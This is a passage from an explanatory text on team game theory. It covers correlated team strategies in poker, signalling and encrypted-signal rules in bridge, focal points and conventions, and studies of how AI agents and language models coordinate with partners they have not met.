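| Kuhn, 4 ranks | 2018 | 0.0369 | 0.0215 | −0.0474 |
| | exact | 0.0379 | 0.0265 | −0.0417 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 2018 | 0.1533 | 0.0529 | −0.0412 |
| | exact | 0.1987 | 0.2530 | 0.2148 |
| Leduc, 4 ranks | 2018 | 0.0829 | −0.0290 | −0.1901 |
| | exact | 0.1859 | 0.1826 | 0.1073 |

The negative 2018 results for Leduc poker came from stopping the calculation too early, and an optimal team in fact wins from every seat. The negative result for Kuhn poker is correct, as even a perfectly coordinated team loses about 0.04 chips per hand if the lone player acts third. This is probably because the lone player sees both teammates act before its first decision. The loss shrinks to 0.014 chips with 12 ranks, and with only three ranks the team breaks even from every seat.

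Some seats are better than others, so a team's value can be negative even when coordination helps. The benefit of coordination can be measured by comparing the team's payoff with what the same two players would get in the same seats if they randomised separately. Farina and colleagues made this comparison in 2018 for Kuhn poker with the lone player acting second. They reported that coordination raised the team's payoff from 0.0237 to 0.0335 with four ranks, and from 0.0198 to 0.0333 with seven.

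These gains look too large. The exact value for four ranks is 0.0265, so no team can guarantee 0.0335. The separate strategies already guaranteed 0.0237, so the gain must be less than 0.003 chips per hand. For seven ranks, the coordinated strategies guaranteed 0.0271 in the paper's own worst-case test. That is still more than 0.0198, but the software had not proved its separate strategies optimal, so the true gain could be smaller than the difference.

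Whether fictitious team-play was faster than Celli and Gatti's earlier exact method depended on the number of ranks in Kuhn poker. The paper measured accuracy as a share of the range between the team's best and worst possible results, which is 6 chips in Kuhn poker and 21 in Leduc. With seven ranks in Kuhn poker, fictitious team-play reached an accuracy of 0.5% in 24 minutes, while the exact method took 2 hours 50 minutes. With four ranks, the exact method was faster, at 9 seconds against 72.

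In three-rank Leduc poker, where the earlier method ran out of memory, fictitious team-play reached 1% accuracy in about an hour and a half but had not reached 0.5% after 24 hours. One percent of 21 chips is 0.21 chips, almost as much as the 0.2530 the team can win from those seats. A result that looks accurate by this measure can therefore still be wrong about whether the team wins or loses chips.

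### A few envelopes are often enough

*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (2020) reported that a team can often get its best possible payoff with a handful of well-chosen envelopes, whereas a plan with thousands would be of little use to human partners. These envelopes are slightly more flexible than the ones described so far, because only one partner gets a fixed sheet. The other gets a mixed strategy and randomises privately during play.

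The 2021 paper gives detailed results. In the table, "one envelope" means that the partners always use the same envelope, so they need no random draw before play.

| Game | One envelope | Two | Three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 12 ranks, lone player first | 0.0470 | 0.0655 | 0.0663 | 0.0664 |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 0.2389 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, lone player third | 0.1461 | 0.1672 | 0.1910 | 0.2148 |
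| Leduc, 2 ranks, two raises, lone player second | 0.3125 | 0.5660 | 0.6274 | 0.6284 |

In Goofspiel, players bid cards from their hands for prizes that appear one at a time. A team can play optimally with two envelopes, although the general bound allows for 1,630. In Leduc poker, a team may need more. With three ranks and the lone player acting third, three envelopes give the team only 89% of its best payoff.

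The same paper introduced a faster way to compute the full solution. The program keeps a short list of joint plans and uses linear programming to find the best probabilities for them, along with the lone player's best strategy against that list. It then searches for a joint plan that would do better against this strategy. If it finds one, it adds the plan to the list and repeats; otherwise, the current solution is optimal.

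Celli and Gatti's method also uses this approach, called *column generation*, but Farina and colleagues found a much better way to search for the next plan. In Kuhn poker with 12 ranks and the lone player third, their program found the optimum in 5 seconds. Fictitious team-play took 4 hours 42 minutes to get within 50% of it.

They also identified a class of games for which a program can find the best coordinated strategy in polynomial time. Goofspiel belongs to this class because all players see every random event, so no teammate holds a card dealt in secret.

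### A coordinator who never sees the cards

*Efficient representations* instead builds a version of the game in which the team has nothing to forget. In poker, an imaginary coordinator hears every bet but sees no private cards. At each turn, the coordinator gives a teammate an instruction that covers every card they might hold, such as "bet with a king, otherwise check". The teammate follows the part that fits their card. If the teammate then checks, the coordinator knows that they don't have a king.

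The coordinator learns about private cards only through public moves, so it never has to forget one. It therefore has perfect recall, and the standard methods for two-player games apply. In a real game, the partners can do without a coordinator by drawing its strategy at random beforehand and each working out the instructions alone from the public moves.

The drawback is the huge number of possible instructions. With two options and eight possible cards, the coordinator can choose from 2⁸, or 256, instructions in a single turn. But much of the resulting game tree is repetitive. If two histories leave the coordinator with the same possibilities for the teammates' cards and the same position in the game, the best way to continue is the same. The paper therefore merges these branches into a compact graph. For Kuhn poker with eight ranks, the coordinator's game has 618 million positions, while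 the team's graph has fewer than 16 million connections.

The graph has at most |H|(b + 1)^(k+1) connections, where |H| is the number of positions in the original game, b is the largest number of options in any position, and k measures how much the teammates' private information can differ. In the poker games below, k is twice the number of ranks, counting each rank once per teammate. The times include building the graph or setting up the program, and the lone player acts third.

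| Game | Positions | k | Time with compact graph | Time with column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, one bet per round | 12,688 | 6 | 0.5 s | 46 s |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, up to five bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | over 6 hours |

The compact graph works best for long games with few possible private hands, and column generation works best for short games with many. Neither makes full-sized poker manageable. In Texas hold'em, each player can have any of 1,326 two-card hands, so k can reach 2,652 for a team of two.

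The paper also shows that the problem gets harder if the opponents are a team too. Deciding whether a team can guarantee a given payoff is NP-complete against a lone player and Δ₂ᴾ-complete against another coordinated team. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP questions.

### When the team does not know which game it is playing

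A TMECor protects the team against every strategy of the lone player, but only in the game the team analysed. If the partners are wrong about the payoffs or the odds, the guarantee may not hold. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) study teams that do not know the opponent's *type*, a private fact that affects the payoffs. In one of their games, three attackers have to capture a flag at the end of one of three corridors. The two defenders know which corridor it is, but the attackers cannot tell until they get close.

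A simpler example shows the choices open to such a team. Suppose the attackers can go left or right. They earn 10 for capturing a flag on the left, 2 for capturing one on the right, and nothing for going the wrong way. They believe the flag is on the left with probability 0.6.

If they trust this estimate, they should always go left, for an expected payoff of 6. But an opponent who can choose the flag's position would put it on the right, leaving them with 0. The attackers could instead treat the flag's position as another move by the opponent and maximise their worst expected payoff. They would then go left only one time in six, which earns 1.67 wherever the flag is. This protects them against the worst case, but they give up much of the payoff they could have earned if the flag is usually on the left.

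Aggarwal and How focus on *regret*, the difference between what the team could have earned had it known the type and what it earns. If the attackers go left with probability p, their regret is 10(1 − p) when the flag is on the left and 2p when it is on the right. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at p = 5/6.

| Rule | Chance of going left | Payoff, flag left | Payoff, flag right | Largest regret |
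|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Maximise the worst payoff | 1/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 8.33 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 5/6 | 8.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

The last rule, called *minimax regret*, guarantees that, whatever the odds, the team's expected payoff against a given opponent strategy falls short of what a fully informed team would earn by at most the largest regret. In the example, if the flag is equally likely to be on either side, a fully informed team would earn 6 on average and this team would earn 4.33.

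However, minimax regret ignores the estimate, so a very unlikely type can strongly influence the team's strategy. Aggarwal and How propose a compromise in which rare types must stay rare but the probabilities of the others can change freely. In their example, the team has five options and believes that the three types have probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. Pure minimax regret assigns a 39% probability to an option that suits only the rarest type. Under the compromise, the team assumes that this type's true probability is at most 0.15, and drops the option.

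Across all odds that respect this limit, the compromise earned 0.735 on average, against 0.696 for a rule that maximises the worst payoff. Its worst payoff was lower, at 0.435 against 0.627. The better rule therefore depends on whether the team expects the odds to vary widely or expects an enemy to choose them. The opponent had only one available action, so this example tests how to deal with uncertainty rather than how well teammates work together.

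Joint plans still matter when the type is unknown. Aggarwal and How's proof that their equilibrium exists assumes that a blend of two team strategies never earns less than the corresponding average of their payoffs. This is true if the teammates randomly draw one joint plan together, but it can fail if they randomise separately. In the coin game, for example, blending "both heads" and "both tails" separately sometimes produces mismatched coins.

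## Passing information through ordinary moves

In the three-coin game, a joint plan is enough because the teammates only need to show the same side. In the last section's game of doors, the spy also has to tell the partner which door is correct, so the spy needs a move that the partner can see.

Suppose there are two doors, and the spy can either check or bet. The teammates agree beforehand that a check means the left door and a bet means the right one, so they win every time. The lone player sees the signal too, but already knows which door is correct. Farina and colleagues write that such an agreement lets partners pass information "in the clear", through moves that everybody sees.

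### Reading a partner's move

Most signals are less tidy, because players also use their moves to win the game. Suppose a poker player holds a king or a queen with equal probability. The player always bets with a king, and bets one time in three with a queen. A partner who knows this and sees a bet can work out the chance of a king with Bayes' rule, which weights each possible card by how often a player holding it would make that move:

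$$P(\text{king}\mid\text{bet})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13}=\frac34.$$

A check would prove that the player has the queen. If the player bet equally often with both cards, a bet would leave the chance of a king at 1/2.

The partner can do this calculation correctly only if the partner knows what the player would have done with the other card. A partner who wrongly thought that the player never bets with a queen would be certain of a king after every bet, and would be wrong a quarter of the time. Partners therefore need a convention, a shared understanding of what a move means. They can agree on one beforehand or, as the next section explains, sometimes reach one without agreement.

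### What the coordinator learns

*Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) turns this reasoning into a method for solving team games. The method uses an imaginary coordinator like the one in the last section, who gives instructions without seeing the teammates' cards. With two cards and two moves, the coordinator has four possible instructions. The table shows, after each move, the probability the coordinator assigns to the teammate having the king.

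| Instruction | After a bet | After a check |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with either card | 1/2 | cannot happen |
| Check with either card | cannot happen | 1/2 |
| Bet with a king, check with a queen | 1 | 0 |
| Check with a king, bet with a queen | 0 | 1 |

The coordinator can also choose the instruction at random. Suppose it chooses "bet with either card" one time in three, and "bet with a king, check with a queen" the rest of the time. The teammate then bets exactly as often with each card as the poker player above, so a lone player who sees a bet puts the chance of a king at 3/4. But the coordinator knows which instruction it gave, so after a bet it still puts the chance at 1/2 if the instruction was to bet with either card, and is certain of the king otherwise.

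The same bet can therefore give the partner and the lone player different information. In the method of Carminati and colleagues, the lone player sees a team member's move but not the instruction behind it. They prove that an equilibrium of the coordinator's game corresponds to a TMECor of the original game. Actual play has no coordinator, but each partner knows the other's instructions from the joint plan they drew.

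The second teammate usually knows more than the coordinator, because they can see their own card. If the coordinator has narrowed the first teammate's card down to a jack or a queen, and the second teammate holds the only queen, the second teammate knows that the first has the jack.

Ruling out cards also makes the game easier to solve. With three possible cards and two moves, the coordinator has 2³, or 8, instructions to choose from. Whichever card the teammate holds, two of these instructions leave all three cards possible after the move, four leave two cards, and two reveal the card. At the teammate's next turn, the coordinator then needs to consider only 8, 4 or 2 instructions, respectively. Carminati and colleagues calculated that, for a player who makes ten such decisions in a row, ruling out cards reduces the coordinator's game from 460 million decision points to 255,000.

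### What a signal costs

The lone player can also learn from a signal, sometimes more than the partner does. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first teammate bets with the king and otherwise checks.

If the first teammate checks, a partner with the queen can work out that the first teammate has the jack, so the lone player has the king. The lone player learns nothing from the check because they hold the king. But if the partner has the king and the lone player has the queen, the partner learns nothing from the check, while the lone player can work out who holds each card.

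A move that works as a signal can also be a poor move. In the two-door game, suppose the team earns 1 for choosing the correct door, and a bet lowers its payoff by 0.4. If a bet always means "right", the lone player will always choose the right door, and the team will earn 0.6, which is more than the average of 1/2 from guessing. If a bet lowered the payoff by 0.6, signalling would earn only 0.4, and the team would do better to guess.

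A signal is worth sending only if the team gains more from the partner's better decisions than it loses from the move itself and from the lone player's better decisions. In poker, a team has to weigh all three, because a bet puts chips at risk and every player can learn from it.

### A code that only the partner can read

A shared random draw can keep the lone player from reading the signal, as an example in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* shows. The example can be put as a card game. The first teammate looks at a card that is equally likely to be red or black, then announces a colour, truthfully or not. The second teammate and the lone player hear the announcement, and each secretly guesses the card's colour. The team scores 1 if the second teammate is right and the lone player is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

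An honest announcement would be useless, because the lone player would always guess correctly too. A false one would be no better if the lone player knew it was false. To see what the teammates can achieve by randomising separately, let q be the probability that the card is red after a particular announcement, and g the probability that the second teammate then guesses red. The team wins with probability qg if the lone player guesses black, and (1 − q)(1 − g) if the lone player guesses red. These are the same expressions as in the three-coin game, so the smaller one can't exceed 1/4. The team can reach 1/4 by announcing and guessing at random, in which case the announcement carries no information. The team's expected score is then −1/2.

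Now suppose the teammates secretly flip a coin before the game. If it lands heads, the first teammate announces the true colour. If it lands tails, the first teammate announces the opposite colour and the second reverses it. The second teammate therefore always guesses correctly. The lone player hears "red" equally often whether the card is red or black, so the announcement doesn't help them and they are wrong half the time. The team wins with probability 1/2, for an expected score of 0. It can't do better, because a lone player who guesses at random is right half the time whatever the team does.

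The coin and the announcement are useful only in combination, as the team's best guaranteed chance of winning shows.

| | No announcement | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|
| No shared coin | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shared coin | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With both the announcement and the coin, the teammates do as well as if they could talk privately. The coin alone gives the second teammate no information about the card, and without the coin, any information the teammates share also reaches the lone player.

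Cryptographers call this kind of code a one-time pad, and it has the same weaknesses here. The coin has to be fair. If it landed heads 60% of the time, a lone player who knew this could believe every announcement and be right 60% of the time, so the team's chance of winning would fall to 40%. The teammates also need a new flip for each round, just as they could use each flip in the last section's list only once. If they reused a flip after the lone player had seen the card, the lone player could decode the next announcement and the team would certainly lose.

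A secret code can help even when the lone player already knows the information. In the two-door game with a bet that costs 0.4, the lone player decides which door is correct and picks the one that the team must bet to signal. If the teammates use a secret coin flip to decide which door a bet stands for, the lone player can't tell which door will require the bet. The team then bets half the time on average, so it earns 0.8 instead of 0.6.

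### When the moves cannot carry the message

No code works if the partner can't see the move. Farina and colleagues give an example in which the lone player first goes left or right. The first teammate sees this and chooses between two moves. The second teammate then chooses E or F without having seen either of the earlier moves. For every joint plan the team might use,

$$P(F\mid\text{left}) = P(F\mid\text{right}).$$

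The second teammate's sheet contains only one choice, E or F, and the team draws the sheet before the lone player moves. So the choice can't depend on what the lone player does.

The example has no payoffs, but adding some shows what the team loses. Suppose the team scores 1 if the second teammate plays E after left or F after right, and 0 otherwise. The team can guarantee at most 1/2, by choosing E or F at random. If the second teammate could see the first teammate's move, a simple code would raise this guarantee to 1.

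The team can still coordinate its moves in this game. It could succeed every time if it instead scored 1 for pairing the first teammate's first move with E or their second move with F. The second teammate knows from the joint plan what the first will do after left and after right, so the team can choose moves for both cases that match the same letter. But the team can't tell the second teammate which way the lone player went.

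Often the partner can see the spy's move, but there are too few possible moves to convey everything. Suppose the spy can choose between two free moves and there are ten doors. The partner can respond to each move with only one door, so at most two of the ten doors can lead to a win. The team's best plan is to pick two doors at random beforehand and have the spy signal which of them is correct. The team wins if the correct door is one of the two, so its chance of winning rises from 1/10 to 2/10. A second visible move by the spy would give four possible signals and raise the chance to 4/10. Four moves would give 16 signals, enough to identify any of the ten doors.

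### Signals and secret codes in bridge

Bridge has four players in two partnerships. After an auction, one player becomes the declarer. The declarer's partner, the dummy, lays their cards face up on the table, and the declarer plays both hands. The other two players, the defenders, are then a team of two against one. Each defender sees their own 13 cards and the dummy's, but not their partner's.

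Defenders signal with the cards they play. A defender who can't win a trick often has several losing cards to choose from, so using one to signal may do little harm to their hand. In the standard method, a high card encourages the partner to continue the suit and a low card discourages it. "Upside-down" signalling reverses these meanings. Defenders can also use high and low cards to show whether they have an even or odd number of cards in a suit, or to suggest a different suit.

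Bridge partners may signal only through their choice of card. The English Bridge Union's *Blue Book* (2024) forbids players from using information they gain from a partner's hesitation or mannerisms. Under the laws of the game, it is "the gravest possible offence" for partners to exchange information through prearranged methods that the laws don't allow. A commentary from New Zealand Bridge describes the discovery in 2015 that some world-class players appeared to have done this regularly.

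The law set out in the World Bridge Federation's *Partnership Understandings* also requires partners to disclose their methods to opponents, including habits they have never discussed but know from playing together. English pairs have to give their opponents a completed card describing their methods. If a player repeatedly departs from those methods, the departures can become an implicit agreement, which the pair also has to disclose.

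Disclosing the method would not stop a secret code. In the red-and-black game, the teammates could tell the lone player how their code works and lose nothing, as long as they kept the result of the coin flip secret. Bridge authorities therefore need a separate rule against such codes, which the American Contract Bridge League's *Convention Charts* (2025) call "encrypted signals". The declarer may know the method but lacks the "key" that gives a card its meaning.

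The deal can provide such a key, so the defenders don't need to flip a coin before play. Suppose the auction has shown that the declarer has exactly five spades, and the dummy has three, so the defenders have the other five. A defender with four of them knows that their partner has one, while the declarer knows only the total. The defenders could agree that whoever has more spades will use standard signals and the other will use upside-down ones. Each could then read the other's signals, but the declarer could not tell whether a high card was encouraging or discouraging. The key would work until the declarer figured out how the spades were divided.

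The ACBL gives this agreement as an example of an encrypted signal and bans such signals at every level of its charts. The English Bridge Union and the European Bridge League (*Systems Policy*, 2026) have similar bans. A pair may still change its method in a way the declarer can follow, such as by using standard signals on the first trick and upside-down signals afterwards.

The line is harder to draw when the hidden information determines what a signal is about. Suppose the dummy has a long suit without the ace, and the declarer has no other way to reach the dummy's cards. The defender without the ace may show how many cards they have in the suit, to help their partner decide when to take the ace. The defender with the ace may use the same kind of card to signal something else. A declarer who doesn't know where the ace is can't be sure which meaning a card has. The ACBL does not count this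 as encryption, because the hidden information affects only the type of signal, not whether high or low cards carry a given meaning. The English Bridge Union treats it as an exception to its ban and requires full disclosure.

Individual defenders can still mislead the declarer. The World Bridge Federation's revised rules on deception (2024) allow a player to deceive an opponent with a card, provided that no concealed partnership understanding protects the deception. For example, a defender may sometimes play a misleading card at random, if their partner has no more reason than the declarer to expect it.

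Bridge defenders can agree on a strategy and randomise privately, but they can't use a secret shared key to give their cards different meanings. Their situation is therefore closer to a TME than to a TMECor. In the red-and-black game, a rule that made the teammates reveal their coin flip would cut their best guaranteed chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/4.

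## Coordinating with no signal and no prior agreement

Two strangers an app has just paired have no prior agreement, unlike bridge partners, who can agree on a method before play but have to disclose it. In the three-coin game the strangers can't signal either, because all three players reveal their coins at once, so each can only try to work out what the other will do.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City without arranging it beforehand. A popular answer was noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. The American Economic Association describes such a *focal point* as a solution that somehow stands out as the natural answer. Many other meeting places would work just as well, but each person expects the other to think of the station.

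In informal experiments that Schelling reported in 1957, people also beat chance at games such as naming the same side of a coin. Their success depends on a shared background, so visitors from another country might think of a different landmark. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) with people, raises a similar concern. If different options stand out to models and to humans, the two may fail to coordinate when they can't say much to each other.

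### Conventions

People who face the same problem repeatedly can settle into a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 definition of convention in five conditions. Everyone follows the pattern, and everyone expects the others to follow it. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Each wants everybody to conform, provided that at least all but one do. Finally, there is another, incompatible pattern that they would want everybody to follow if nearly everybody did. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

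Driving on the right fits the definition. Driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it, but nobody wants to be the only one.

A convention can also tell people to follow a shared signal. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, two friends want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. If they meet, the one who gets their favourite scores 2 and the other scores 1, and if they don't meet, both score 0. In the equilibrium where they randomise separately, each averages 2/3. If both follow a single coin toss, they always meet and each averages 3/2. Traffic lights coordinate drivers in the same way. Everybody can see the light, which does no harm because no driver gains from a collision.

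### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, proposed a way to coordinate by reasoning alone. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If a decision problem also has one rational answer, perfectly rational people in identical positions will all reach it. Each should therefore make the choice that would be best if everyone made it. Hofstadter called people *superrational* if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

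He tested the idea in 1983 by sending twenty friends a prisoner's dilemma. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their games with all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six cooperators earned $15 each.

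Several of the defectors argued that their choice could not affect anyone else's, and that defecting paid more whatever the others did. Hofstadter agreed that there was no influence, but thought a rational person's choice was still evidence of what other rational people would choose. His argument is stronger the more alike the reasoners are. His friends split 14 to 6, so one friend's choice was weak evidence about another's. The argument works much better for two copies of the same computer program.

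Superrational players can use the same strategy and still act differently if the strategy is random. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person replies. If all twenty decide to reply, or all decide not to, they all lose. They should instead each reply with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one reply about 38% of the time.

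### The three-coin game without a signal

These ideas can be compared on the three-coin game. The comparison is calculated here from the game's rules and is not a published result.

If heads is a focal point, both teammates will show heads and match. But the lone player can notice the same focal point, show tails, and hold them to 0. A convention of showing heads has the same weakness, since Lewis's definition allows outsiders to learn it. Superrational teammates do no better if their reasoning leads to a definite side, because a lone player who can reproduce the reasoning can predict both coins.

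They can escape this by reasoning about probabilities, as in the telegram puzzle. Each will then flip a fair coin, which guarantees the team 1/4, the most that teammates who randomise separately can guarantee. Superrationality therefore leads two strangers to the team-maxmin equilibrium, but to guarantee 1/2 they need a random draw that both of them see and the lone player does not.

| How the teammates choose | How often they match each other | Team's guarantee |
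|---|---|---|
| Same definite reasoning | always | 0 |
| Each leans towards heads, 80% of the time | 68% | 0.04 |
| Separate fair coins | 50% | 0.25 |
| Secret shared coin | always | 0.5 |

In the second row, a weak focal point makes the teammates match more often than they would by flipping fair coins. But it lowers their guaranteed payoff because, without a secret signal, anything that helps them predict each other also helps the lone player predict them.

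The guarantee of 0 assumes a lone player who predicts perfectly. Teammates who always match score 1 − r on average against a lone player who predicts their side correctly with probability r, which beats separate fair coins when r is below 3/4. Two old friends who both think of heads for some private reason could score 1/2 on average against an outsider who must guess. The advantage might last only one round, because the outsider would then have seen them both choose heads.

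Identical programs have the same problem. Two copies that always compute the same answer are perfectly coordinated, but a lone player with a third copy can run it to predict what they will show. Adding randomness to each copy separately brings the team back to 1/4. The copies can be both coordinated and unpredictable only if they draw their random numbers from the same secret, as with the shared number and clock described earlier.

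Being predictable doesn't hurt the team in the two-door game with free moves, because the lone player already knows which door is correct. Two strangers who both knew a convention that a bet means "right" would win every time.

### Other-play

Programs that learn by self-play also develop conventions, often arbitrary ones. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when such a program plays with a partner from a different training run. *Zero-shot coordination* means playing well with an unfamiliar partner from the first game.

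In the simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But agents from separate runs may settle on different levers, and they match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Strangers should choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

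*Other-play* is a training method that finds this answer. It uses the game's *symmetries*, the ways of relabelling its parts that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, these are the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. During training, the program applies a random relabelling φ to the partner's strategy, and the agents maximise their average score over all relabellings:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

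π¹ and π² are the partners' strategies, and J is their expected score. An agent that always pulls the third lever now has a partner who pulls one of the nine at random. Relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever, so a pair that chooses it always matches. Hu and colleagues prove that if designers must build their agents separately and cannot rely on labels, other-play is the best training rule they could all adopt.

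Focal points and other-play therefore depend on different information. The people Schelling asked relied on the name and fame of one station. A player using other-play ignores names and looks for an option that differs from the others in the structure of the game.

In the three-coin game, swapping heads and tails for all three players is a symmetry. Other-play would swap the partner's coin half the time, so each teammate would in effect face a partner showing a fair coin, and the result is again 1/4. The 0.9 lever would not be safe either if a lone player could block one lever each round, because it stands out to that player too.

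### Hanabi with strangers

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players try to build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. Hanabi has no opponent, so it tests only whether partners understand each other.

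Agents that trained together by self-play averaged 23.97 points. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate runs of the same method, the average fell to 2.52. For example, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner read it as "play your second card".

Renaming the colours doesn't change the game, so other-play shuffled them during training. This raised the score of separately trained agents playing together to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict whether a card was playable raised it to 22.07. Some private codes survived the shuffling because they didn't depend on which colour was named. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

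Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The players were not experts, but the result suggests that avoiding arbitrary codes helps with human partners too.

Separate runs of one program may still be more alike than programs by separate teams. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this for other-play by varying details of the network and training procedure. They kept the 11 versions that played well with their own training partners. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for separate runs of the same version. The researchers tested only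 this game and this training method.

### Written conventions

By late 2026, researchers had largely solved the problem of getting agents from separate training runs to play Hanabi well together, but not that of playing with partners who have different habits. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired several methods with a bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. The table gives average scores in two-player games. The bot averages 21.05 with a copy of itself.

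| Method | With its own partner | With a separate run | With the human-convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a bonus for random moves | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 21.69 |

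A training bonus for random moves made agents from separate training runs almost perfectly compatible with each other. It barely helped them play with the bot, since agents can all learn the same way of playing even if nobody else uses it.

Claude Fable 5.1 is a language model that worked here as a coding agent, able to write, run and revise programs. It had up to two hours to write a program that would play well with unfamiliar partners, and could test its drafts only within its own session. Even without the conventions, its program did much better with the bot than the self-play agents. A written description of the conventions added another five points. For the last row, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play while also rewarding it for choosing the same moves as Fable's program.

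The bot's partners in the last two rows have read the rules the bot follows, so they are not quite strangers. Human players who meet for the first time often have the same advantage.

Coding agents also did well without written conventions. In the cooking game Overcooked V2, some kitchens require partners to form a convention during play. In one of these, self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with partners from other runs, while Fable's programs scored 174 and 172. The models' prior knowledge of the game may have helped. However, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six standard kitchens, and its programs still beat all the earlier methods the study compared with separate runs. Similar training data may also lead models to interpret actions in similar ways, much as living in the same city helps people find each other.

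### Conventions that only seem natural

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results with mostly older models. In one of its games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which one it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal for free by leaving a light on or off, or spend 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game to gain 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess to gain half a point.

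Partners with a convention for the light would earn 10. Strangers who each pick one of the two possible conventions at random would average 0, so they should remove the wall and earn 5. Instead, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog.

Programs written by the models had similar trouble. Some paired "cat" with "on" because each came first in its list. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0, and so paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order is no more reliable, because the German word for dog, *Hund*, comes before the word for cat, *Katze*.

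Players may also have to choose between a focal point and a higher payoff. In a version of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the better-paying lever.

A short set of written principles helped models in the cat-and-dog game, where they then consistently removed the wall. The instruction was to reject any signalling convention that the models could swap for an equivalent one, which is close to a verbal version of other-play. But the same principles made the models too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention during play.

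Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues also told each model that its partner was an identical copy. By Hofstadter's argument, this should have helped, since a copy ought to find the same convention natural. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but now did so only about 5% of the time. Instead, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

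The two studies are not directly comparable because the coding agents of Chirra and colleagues could test and revise their programs, and most of the models in that study were newer. But newer models are not always better at this kind of coordination. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Thirteen models that know their partner is a copy

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen language models on a wider range of games. The researchers told each model only that the other players were the same model. The copies could not communicate and played each game once, with no memory of earlier trials. In the two-player games, each copy saw the payoff table and gave a probability for each of its two to ten actions. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like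 coordination.

They scored each result against a Nash equilibrium. Let a be the two players' combined expected payoff, N their combined payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and O and W the best and worst combined payoffs in the table. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a\ge N,\\[2ex]\dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a<N.\end{cases}$$

A score of 0 means the players do as well as in equilibrium, 1 is the best possible result and −1 is the worst. For example, if the restaurant payoffs were instead 3 for the friend who gets their favourite and 2 for the other, randomising separately in equilibrium would give the friends a combined 2.4. If they met, they would get a combined 5, for a score of 1. If each insisted on their own favourite, they would get nothing, for a score of −1.

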